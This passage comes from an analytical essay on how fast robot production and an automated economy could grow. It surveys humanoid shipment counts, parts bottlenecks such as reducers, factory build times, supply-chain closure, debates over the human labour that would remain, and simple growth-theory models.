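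Someone still has to put the unique machines together. Drexler accepts that this needs human-like adaptability but considers it unimportant because it happens rarely. Installation is rare in an ordinary factory, which installs its equipment once and then runs it for years. In an economy that doubled every year, half the machines would be less than a year old, so installing them would be a large and permanent part of the work. Drexler suggests designing products for automatic installation, such as solar panels that a machine can lay in rows. This would help most where there are many identical units.

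Factories would most likely use special machines for repeated motions and more flexible robots for installation, repair and unforeseen tasks. Many of the flexible robots need not look like people. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* suggests wheels for indoor work and humanoids for uneven ground. Brooks predicts that the robots companies call humanoids will come to have wheels, one to three arms and often simple grippers. Legged robots can also injure people nearby if they fall. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by about eight, and the energy it can release in a fall by at least as much, so Brooks advises staying three metres away from a full-size walking robot. This danger would matter less in a factory without people.

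Human-like bodies would be most useful at the start. The first robots would have to work in existing factories, with doors, stairs and controls made for people, and rebuilding those factories would take time and labour. Factories built later could be designed for robots.

### Wear and repair

Robots also have to keep working over time to be useful for manual jobs. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades and heals when cut, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Six years before the debate, he saw that Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, and suspects a combination of reliability, the cost of human maintenance and thin profits.

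The cost of robot labour depends greatly on how long the robot lasts. Leaving out electricity and repairs, a $30,000 robot (Binder's example price) that worked day and night for a year before being scrapped would cost about $3.40 an hour. One that lasted a week would cost about $180 an hour. Lee gives a less extreme example, in which a robot goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. The owner then pays for a motor, the repair and the lost time rather than for a new robot.

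Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly change the growth rate, because they make up a small share of what an automated economy produces. Robots that wore out ten times as fast would have a roughly similar effect. His result could therefore still hold if robots lasted months instead of years, but probably not if they lasted only a week.

Repairs would also take up robots' time. If each robot needed eight hours of attention from another robot every week, repairs would occupy about 5% of the fleet, which seems tolerable. It is less clear that robots could do the repairs at all, because finding and replacing a worn part inside a cramped casing takes dexterity they now lack. Designers could make this easier by building robots from modules. A robot in the field would then only have to unbolt a whole elbow and fit another, and the worn one could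 go to a workshop whose machines handled only elbows.

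## How many robots are made, at what cost, and how fast output could rise

Even robots that work well and are easy to repair would change little until companies could make millions of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each main type companies made in 2025 and how fast output was growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time on the 2022–2025 trend |
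|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Arms have the longest record of factory work, and their numbers are growing most slowly, though China's industrial expansion set off a new wave of orders in the 2010s after a long plateau. Humanoid numbers are growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 gives about 75 million a year, which Denain and Rivière call much more speculative than their other projections. They have more confidence in the trend for quadrupeds, which companies buy for inspection and security. Chinese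 makers sell the simplest quadrupeds for about $1,600.

### Counting humanoids in 2026

Humanoid output has kept growing at close to its earlier pace. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year before. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports the firm's count for the third quarter, over 16,000, which brings the nine-month total above 38,000. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the total for the year would be about 54,000. That would be 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

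Other counts for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. The lowest comes from the Californian firm Smart Analytics Global, GDN Online reports. A Chinese industry alliance puts shipments by Chinese makers alone at over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The highest count, also for China alone, comes from another Chinese industry body, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

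The totals from the two research firms differ by 2,900 robots, and about 2,400 of that difference comes from their shipment figures for two companies. Counterpoint puts shipments at 9,700 for AgiBot, based in Shanghai, and over 7,000 for Unitree, based in Hangzhou, while Smart Analytics Global puts them at 8,400 and 5,900.

The Chinese totals are harder to explain. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, points out that the report behind the highest count did not disclose its method. An earlier report that gave 14,400 for all of 2025 didn't either, so comparing the two could greatly exaggerate growth.

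Part of the gap may come from differing definitions of "humanoid". IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) counts wheeled robots with a human-like upper body as humanoids. Robotics Press' *AGIBOT Ranks #1 Global Humanoid Shipments 2025* reports that about 1,400 of AgiBot's first 5,000 robots were mobile manipulators, not two-legged machines.

Totals also depend on whether they count robots built, shipped or sold. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. The gap between production and shipments may have widened since. According to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), Unitree's cumulative output of two-legged humanoids reached about 18,000 in August 2026. If it built few before 2025, it built well over 10,000 in the first seven and a half months of 2026, whereas research firms estimate that it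 shipped 5,900 to 7,000 in the first six. The extra six weeks probably don't explain the whole difference. A total that included unsold robots and those that makers keep for their own use could therefore be much larger than Counterpoint's, but Counterpoint's is the safer figure because it comes with a breakdown by company.

Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot's cumulative output reached 20,000 robots by September. The total had passed 5,000 in December 2025 and 10,000 in March. AgiBot, the largest maker, therefore made roughly 5,000 robots a quarter throughout. Its production rate seems to have risen little during 2026, so the growth in the third quarter probably came from other makers.

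Chinese companies made over 97% of the humanoids in Smart Analytics Global's count. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites the bank Barclays for a Chinese share of about 85% and reports that Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

Tesla has since begun early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, on a line meant for a million robots a year. Elon Musk said in October that reaching this rate would take at least another year and that other companies would get their first robots around the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists the hands, durability and the AI as the unsolved problems. Tesla did not disclose how many robots it is making (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk expects the one in shortest supply to limit the pace of production.

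Figure had built 1,000 of its third-generation humanoids by November, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*. Figure has shown that its line can finish one robot an hour. At that rate, the line would make 8,760 robots a year if it never stopped and about 2,000 on a single shift.

### Who buys humanoids

Few of these robots do productive work. More than 60% of those that Counterpoint counted in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the recording of training data. Another 19% went to services, such as guiding visitors. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. Some of those are still being tested, such as the robots from UBTECH, another Chinese maker, that sort and assemble parts on trial production lines.

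By contrast, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. The large difference probably arises because "commercial" can include a robot that a shopping centre rents for dance performances.

Industry's share is rising, but most of the growth in the third quarter still came from parks, shops and other public places. A theme park can justify buying a robot that draws a crowd, even if it does less work than an employee. The number of theme parks is limited, so this demand could run out long before output reached the millions. But if robots became good at manual work, demand would far exceed what the present trend suggests. The trend is better evidence about supply than about demand, because it shows that makers can more than triple their output in a year, at least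 from a low base and with little automation of their own.

### What a humanoid costs

Humanoid sales passed $500 million in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. Across 16,000 robots, that averages about $31,000 each. The average is low because entertainers and researchers often buy small models. UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids and related services, or roughly $114,000 per robot. 1X is taking preorders for its home robot, NEO, at $20,000, according to Sacra's *Figure 03 Brings Humanoids Home*.

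The parts alone typically cost between $30,000 and $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*.

| Parts | Share of the cost of parts |
|---|---|
| Actuators, the units of motor and gears that move the joints | 40–60% |
| Cameras, force sensors and other sensing | 10–20% |
| Computers and control electronics | 10–15% |
| Frame | 5–10% |
| Battery | 5–10% |

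Batteries and motors are already cheap because electric cars use so many of them, but precision gears and force sensors have no comparable market. Their suppliers won't build large production lines without large orders, and robot makers won't get large orders until the parts are cheaper. McKinsey says the industry's usual long-term target is a cost below $20,000 per robot.

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, calculates how far volume alone could bring the cost down. He starts from $100,000 per robot and 10,000 robots a year, and assumes the same learning curve as for solar panels, with costs 20% lower after each doubling. Ten doublings raise production about a thousandfold, to 10 million a year, and bring the cost down to about $10,000, roughly as much as a car costs to make. (Learning curves usually relate cost to cumulative rather than yearly production, but the two rise by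 similar factors when growth is fast and steady.)

The result depends heavily on the 20%, which Todd considers a reasonable middle value because estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. After the same ten doublings, the robot would cost $60,000 at 5% and $600 at 40%. Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall to $2,000. A humanoid contains only a tenth as much material as a car, so he takes a tenth of $10,000 and doubles it in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make.

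A $10,000 robot that ran day and night for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance would roughly double that figure, and electricity would add 3 cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects this cost to become negligible within six years as algorithms improve. The total would then be under $1 an hour, a small fraction of any wage in a rich country.

The three-year lifespan is the most doubtful assumption. In October, Musk spoke of making sure that Optimus doesn't wear out after a month. A one-month lifespan would raise the hardware cost to nearly $14 an hour.

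### Converting car factories

Todd also considers how soon industry could make a billion robots a year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each weigh 135 billion kilograms in total. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If car factories could produce half that total weight in robots, they would make about 840 million robots a year. Todd thinks converting the factories might take less than five years, because car companies switched to planes and tanks about that quickly in the Second World War. Without the conversion, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

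But weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. One of Todd's readers objects that factories are rarely the bottleneck, since a car plant depends on several layers of suppliers, and that robots need far more precision than cars. The reader thinks complex robots are still built by hand and that scaling up would take 20 years. AgiBot's 20,000 robots count against the claim about hand-building, but the point about suppliers is sound, and McKinsey's analysis supports it. A converted car plant could assemble robots only as fast as other factories supplied the gears for their joints.

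### What past surges in demand suggest

Denain and Rivière examine the suppliers in more detail, assuming that robots become able to do most manual tasks and that money stops being a constraint. They first look at how much faster companies expanded production when a war suddenly raised demand. The table gives the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock.

| Product | Before | After | After divided by before |
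|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the normal range. Synthetic rubber is far above that range because the industry started from almost nothing, and it still took four years to build.

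For humanoids, they assume that growth slows from its present rate to a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, and that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Output in the third quarter of 2026 was already equivalent to 64,000 a year, so the 2027 figure looks realistic. A shock at that point would raise growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. After three years at that rate, output would reach between 9 and 34 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

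Robot output could grow faster than output did in these precedents, because robots that replaced manual workers would be worth more to their buyers than any product in the table, so companies would try harder to remove obstacles. It could also grow more slowly, because in the wartime precedents governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

### How long factories take to build

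Denain and Rivière think a robot factory could realistically be built in six to nine months in China with an unlimited budget, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. Ford's Louisville plant took eight to ten months to switch to electric vehicles.

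To estimate how many factories the world would need, Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility. It makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year on 70,000 square feet, and its target is 10,000. They assume it could realistically make 6,000 a year, about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. At that output per square foot, 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

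The staffing estimate may be too low. RoboFab plans for 500 workers, and staffing all the floor space at the same ratio would require nearly 800,000. Larger plants should need fewer people per robot, but perhaps not as few as the estimate implies. The world's manufacturers could manage even 800,000 workers, so construction time is the more serious limit.

### Which parts would run out

Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly production of each component by the number that one humanoid needs. This gives the most humanoids that companies could make each year if they used the entire supply of that component. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that robot makers could use ten or even a hundred times as many as now, but other parts would run out sooner.

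| Component | Humanoids a year that present supply allows |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

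A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. It converts the motor's fast, weak spin into slower, stronger motion, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, including six planetary ones, mostly in joints that carry weight, and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly nine times the likely total for 2026. If output kept doubling every seven months, it would reach that limit in 2028.

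The real limit is lower because other machines use these parts too. Robotic arms have reducers in their joints, so putting all reducers into humanoids would stop production of the arms that factories already rely on.

More dexterous hands could further reduce the number of humanoids that the present supply of reducers allows. The robot in this calculation has fairly simple hands, whereas Optimus has 50 actuators in its hands and 28 in the rest of its body. Denain and Rivière say that such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. If each humanoid needed three times as many strain-wave reducers, the compact type that suits wrists and fingers, present supply would be enough for only about 330,000 robots. Companies might avoid this by starting with warehouse work and light manufacturing, where simple grippers are often good enough.

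McKinsey worries most about strain-wave reducers and planetary roller screws, and less about cycloidal reducers. The two analyses are compatible, since Denain and Rivière measure what suppliers make now, while McKinsey also considers how hard it would be to make more. Few companies produce strain-wave reducers, and a new production line needs special tools, precise measuring equipment and a long period of testing. McKinsey also sees a risk in the supply of rare-earth magnets, which the table leaves out. Strong motors need these magnets, and China does about 90% of rare-earth processing. Its export licensing has already disrupted supply, and Musk has said that a magnet shortage affected Optimus.

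None of these limits is permanent. Reducers need micrometre tolerances, which are much looser than the nanometre tolerances of computer chips, and they can be made without clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already expanding fast and accepting low profits. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and think it could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. That would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

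### What output could be by the end of 2030

Even if demand surged at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of parts, leaving about two years for rapid growth before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by then, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible if makers of precision reducers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably simple hands. For quadrupeds, which need fewer of these reducers, their central estimate is 8 to 15 million.

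Market researchers expect far fewer humanoids. IDC forecasts 510,000 in 2030 and Smart Analytics Global about half a million. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone, which according to Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) excludes prototypes, trials and robots that makers use themselves. These forecasters are predicting what will happen, whereas Denain and Rivière ask what companies could do if robots became able to replace most manual workers by the end of 2027. That date looks early given the limited hands and durability of current robots. If the breakthrough came later, there would be larger factories and more suppliers by then, so output could grow from a higher starting level.

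Denain and Rivière also assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the whole expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Both assumptions make their estimates low for a world with AGI. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in the past, but he gives no calculation. AI could help by designing joints that need fewer scarce parts or by getting new production lines working sooner. Robots would make little difference until there were a lot of them, so Denain and Rivière expect them to contribute only after the first few waves of production. More robots on an assembly line would not help if reducers were in short supply, so some would have to work in the reducer factories and in the plants that make machine tools for those factories.

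## How much of the supply chain must run without people

Factories that make gears and machine tools depend on steelworks, which depend on mines. People can keep doing whatever work machines can't, so the supply chain doesn't have to be fully automated at the start. How far output can grow then depends on how much of this work remains for people, where it is and who can do it.

### What closure means

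In 1980, NASA studied a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. The report, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), says a system has closure if its output covers all its inputs. Matter closure means the system can process materials in every way its own construction requires. Energy closure means it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure means it can control all the work.

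To test for parts closure, engineers would list every piece in the factory and check that the factory can make each one. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that the factory also has to make the tools for making those pieces. It must make enough of each piece quickly enough, too, since a factory that can make only one gear a month will not copy itself in a year.

Filling a gap can create new gaps, because each added machine has parts of its own. If each part on the list adds an average of half a new part, the list doubles in length. At 0.9 new parts it becomes ten times as long, and at one or more it never ends. In practice the list does end, because machines share many screws, shafts and motors. Freitas and Merkle cite the factories of the United States as proof that it ends, since together they can make more factories, just as the existing ones had to be made.

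No single site has built a copy of itself without people. Freitas and Merkle credit Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, with almost complete closure for cars. Ford's own mines supplied ore and coal, and the complex made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. But people ran it, and it made cars rather than copies of itself. RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print its own parts, makes about half of them and can't assemble them. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 3* therefore rates it as about a quarter of a self-reproducing machine.

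The last few percent of closure are the hardest. Studies of manufacturing in space concluded that a factory could make 90–96% of what it needed and import the rest as "vitamin parts", such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team calculated that a factory would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product to get over 90% of its materials. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 for one that used 84 elements in the same proportions as American industry. These figures don't apply on Earth, where ores are much richer than lunar soil, but machines that use fewer scarce materials would be easier to multiply here too.

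Microchips usually come first on the list of vitamin parts, the components a self-replicating system imports instead of making, because it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of them. A country that builds robots can import its chips, but the world as a whole has no outside supplier. It already makes all its own parts, materials and energy, but it still needs people to do the work that its machines cannot yet do.

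### Robots that already make robots

The usual example of a factory without people is one owned by FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots. *Beyond chatbots* (IMD, 2025), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, describes the plant, near Mount Fuji, where robots have assembled other robots since 2001 without lights, heat or human supervision.

FANUC itself claims less. Its *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) says that robot cells that could run unmanned for 720 hours, or 30 days, came into use in 2002. A cell is a small group of robots and machine tools, not a whole factory. FANUC's corporate profile (2026) says that it uses many robots to assemble new ones, and that machining can run unattended through nights and weekends. But workers still assemble the heavy units of its injection-moulding machines, with help from collaborative robots, which are designed to work safely beside people. FANUC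 uses those machines to make plastic parts for its robots, so its robot production still depends partly on this human work.

FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that makes robot parts, where automation runs "from input to output". Robots pick raw pieces out of a heap, load them into machine tools and remove the rough edges. Driverless carts move the pieces between steps. If a camera fails to find a piece, the system tries again instead of stopping. Visual inspection and checking screws are still hard to automate. The company also monitors the temperature to prevent heatstroke, which implies that people still work there.

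FANUC had 10,113 employees in March 2025, including those in sales, research and repair. IFR's *FANUC produces 750,000th robot* reports that the company was making about 8,000 robots a month when it reached that total some years earlier. That is very roughly ten robots a year per employee, although many employees work on other products. FANUC also has more than 280 service locations and stocks over 17,000 types of repair part, so keeping robots running requires many people outside the factory.

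Humanoid makers have automated less. UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou in September 2026 under the slogan of robots building robots. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that its Cruzr robots unstack, load and carry goods there alongside human staff. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026) reports that final assembly relies on other equipment, including collaborative arms and power-assisted manipulators. A power-assisted manipulator normally carries the weight of a part while a worker guides it, so people probably still do much of the fitting. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) says only that robots "assist with" manufacturing, testing and storage for now.

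The plant's planned output also suggests that it will run on human working hours. At one robot every ten minutes, a line that never stopped would make about 52,000 a year. UBTECH plans to make a little over 10,000, which would take about 1,700 hours, or less than one shift a day. The company may also expect too few orders or parts to run the line for longer.

A month later, the Chinese carmaker XPENG began automated production of its IRON humanoid in a plant also billed as the first of its kind, according to Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026). Most factories are far less automated. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* gives a world average of 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024. It also describes General Motors' attempt in the 1980s to run a Michigan plant without people. The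 robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit bumpers properly, and the company eventually closed the plant. Better AI should fix the first problem and perhaps the second.

### From a motor back to the mine

People still do some of the work of making the motor in a robot's joint, but FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes extensive automation in the last steps. Robots load the lathes that cut the motor's parts, unload and measure the pressed parts, and cast other parts in metal. Assembly, testing and packaging are also highly automated.

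FANUC buys parts from many suppliers that employ their own staff, so automation is harder to trace outside the company. The motor needs steel, copper and magnets, and its controller needs chips. Machines do nearly all the heavy work in a steelworks, but people monitor the process, replace worn furnace linings and repair the rolling mills. Magnet makers put rare earths through a long series of chemical baths, then press the alloy powder and grind the magnets to shape. Their workers take samples and maintain the equipment. In a chip plant, wafers move between machines automatically, while technicians keep the machines properly adjusted.

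Mining companies have automated some of the largest jobs. Walsh writes that autonomous trucks help keep Australian mines competitive despite high wages, and that Rio Tinto found other work for the 100 drivers replaced at one mine. At oil wells, automation has cut the typical crew from 20 people to five. People still have to change truck tyres and clear jammed crushers.

Machines now do most of the repetitive physical work throughout the supply chain. People still handle installation, inspection, repair and anything that goes wrong. These tasks may be a small share of the work, but every site requires some of them.

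### If people must still do one task in 20

Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks would not prevent an industrial explosion, because workers freed by automation could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, and every product needs all 20. Machines take over 19 of the tasks, and the 95 workers who did them move to the last one. Twenty times as many people now do that task, so output can rise 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, if the machines keep up. If people had to do only 1% of the work, output could rise at most 100-fold, or 6.6 doublings.

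After that, output could grow only as fast as the supply of labour for the last task, unless those workers became more productive. The world's workforce grows by about 1% a year, so output would take around 70 years to double. Economists call a task like this a weak link. Binder expects AI to automate the last tasks before the limit matters. That is plausible given how much AI there would be by then, but these tasks would be left until last because they were the hardest to automate.

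The calculation assumes that everyone can learn the remaining task. If only some of the 95 can, the limit falls quickly.

| Share of freed workers who can do the last task | Possible rise in output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Half | 10.5-fold | 3.4 |
| One in ten | 2.9-fold | 1.5 |
| None | None | 0 |

Workers would also have to change jobs quickly. If output doubled every year, the share of workers doing the last task would go from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40% and then 80%. In the fourth year, 40% of the workforce would have to change jobs. AI that told people what to do through an earpiece would shorten their training, but probably not enough if the task took years of practice. Workers could also come from shops and offices outside the industrial economy, which would raise the limit above 20-fold.

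The calculation also assumes that the human part of a job can be separated from the rest. If each machine needs a person for three minutes in every hour, or 5% of the time, one technician could look after 20 machines only if they stood close together and never needed help at the same moment. If they stood an hour's drive apart, a three-minute repair would take more than two hours, including the drive there and back, and most of the gain would disappear.

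A Siemens plant in Amberg, Germany, shows that a rise of this size is possible in a single factory. According to The Economist, it makes about 20 times as much as when it opened in 1989, with roughly the same number of workers. But the increase took more than 35 years, at about 8% a year, and the comparison doesn't include any workers its suppliers added.

### People at every mine and site

In her debate with Lee in Asterisk, Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to do odd jobs. Lee thought they would need tens of millions. He argued that a robot may do 99% of a job, but somebody has to be there for the other 1%. If industry needs ore from a mine in Chile, that person has to be at that mine. His other examples were logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and moving through crawl spaces.

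The assumption that a job can be divided fails when the work is scattered across sites. A person may be busy for only five minutes a day at one site and still be unable to help at another. The number of people needed then depends more on the number of sites than on how much each produces, so enlarging a mine would take fewer extra people than opening another. Remote control would help where a machine on site could do the job if someone directed it.

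Even so, Lee's estimate leaves room for a lot of growth. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so 50 million would be less than 2% of them. If the number of sites grew tenfold and staffing grew with it, industry would need 500 million. An enormous number of people would have to move to remote places, but high wages could attract some of them. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would hardly slow growth. Lee's objection is much stronger against Cotra's self-sufficient AI, which could not rely on any people.

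Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked Cotra how anyone would automate the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where there is less money to be made. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do most of it. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because their training was broad. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. If it does, nobody will need a separate project for each rare task, and a robot that hauls cable could also climb the pole. Robots would first have to become more dexterous and durable than they are now.

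### Know-how in chip plants

Lee also doubted that AI would know everything it needed to. He imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. The rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing faults.

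Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this tacit knowledge while the experts were still at work, because automating their jobs would be profitable. Cotra also argued that more capable AI could acquire the knowledge itself by reading textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from its mistakes.

Lee questioned whether automation would be so profitable. He guessed that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks, and that the remaining workers are there to fix machines. Replacing them would save their wages but might not produce more chips. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more plants, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he was unsure whether the obstacle to building them was physical work or expertise that is hard to pass on.

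His thought experiment is harsher than an industrial explosion, in which the experts would still be around to teach. The difficulty would be passing on what they know quickly enough to staff new plants every year. AI has a large advantage in this, because once a model had learned a job, every plant could use it. Each new type of machine would still bring problems that neither people nor AI had seen, and learning from mistakes is slow if a batch of chips takes months to finish.

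### Whether chips would hold up the loop

A reader of Binder's technical account asked him about advanced chips, which the reader had assumed would be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital. The reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, but thought doubling chip production every year with current technology could be difficult and wanted to see the problem analysed.

Binder replied that he had calculated how fast an economy could grow once it had the best mix of industries for growth, not how fast today's economy could get there. Chip production would be a small part of that economy, he said, and building more chip plants could make up for the slow construction of each one. He doubted that chips would delay the transition, but he had not studied them in detail and acknowledged that his model might miss a shortage within a larger sector.

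This did not persuade the reader, who questioned whether any amount of spending could expand such a complex industry fast enough. Chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling rather than the first. The objection is reasonable because robots cannot work without chips, and a part that makes up a small share of total cost can still be hard to produce quickly. In the NASA team's terms, Binder's answer better addresses whether the economy could make enough chips than whether it could make them fast enough.

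Another participant asked whether the problem was chips in general or only the most advanced ones. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns, and the machines for it may be hard to build in large numbers. Production of older types of chip should be easier to expand. These are good enough for motor controllers and many sensors, so a shortage of advanced chips would mainly limit the AI that directs the robots.

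How serious that would be depends on how much computing the AI needs. On Binder's central estimate, one server with eight advanced processors could replace more than a hundred workers. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing, the same server would do about an eighth of one worker's job, and the supply of chips could easily limit how many robots could be used. Binder accepts that such inefficient AI could slow growth considerably, but doubts that the inefficiency would last long, because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability keeps falling. Better software would also let existing chips direct more robots while new chip plants were being built.

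## What growth theory predicts when machines replace labour

Economists summarise an economy with a production function, a formula that gives yearly output for any amounts of capital and labour. It can show under what conditions growth could continue without more workers, and whether that growth would stay steady or speed up. It leaves out details such as which chip or gear runs short first.

### Why saving alone cannot sustain growth

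A common version of the production function is Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of technology. The exponents match the shares of income that go to capital and labour, here a third and two-thirds. If labour and technology stay fixed, doubling the capital raises output by only 26%, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines.

However, when capital doubles, so does the amount that wears out. Suppose the capital-output ratio (the value of capital needed for each unit of yearly output) is 2, and a tenth of all capital wears out each year. Replacing the worn-out capital takes 20% of output, so an economy that reinvests 20% does not grow. If it starts to reinvest 50%, capital grows by 15% in the first year, but each new machine adds less output than the last. Growth stops once output is 58% higher, because replacement then takes the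 whole 50%. Even an economy that reinvested everything would raise its output only 2.2-fold before growth stopped.

Lasting growth therefore has to come from more workers or better technology. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of economic models, estimates that technology has made workers in rich countries about 2% more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution.

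### When capital does labour's work

Now suppose machines can do everything workers do. Trammell and Korinek describe the extreme case as Y = AK + BL, in which machines and people add to output separately. A now stands for how many machines one machine can build in a year. People's contribution, BL, hardly changes while AK grows, so output soon becomes almost proportional to capital. Output then grows at s/k − d per year, where s is the share of output reinvested, k is the capital-output ratio (equal to 1/A) and d is the share of capital that wears out each year.

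An economy with a capital-to-output ratio of 2 produces 100 units a year from 200 units of capital. If it reinvests 50 of those 100 units, 20 replace worn-out capital and 30 expand the capital stock. Capital grows by 15%, and so does output, because new robots run the new machines.

At 15% a year, output doubles in 4.6 years. If the economy reinvests all its output, it grows 40% a year and doubles in 1.7 years. It has to reinvest 80% to reach the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Even with full reinvestment, doubling in one year would require a capital-to-output ratio of about 1.3 instead of 2. An automated economy that kept reinvesting only 20% would not grow, so full automation makes an industrial explosion possible but doesn't guarantee one.

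Machines could multiply without human help even if making consumer goods still required labour, a case that Trammell and Korinek also consider. If capital grows by 15% a year and its exponent in the formula for producing consumer goods is a third, consumption grows by only 5% a year. Factories could then multiply much faster than living standards rose. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it relies on a very particular formula for consumer goods, but the growth of the machines themselves doesn't depend on that formula.

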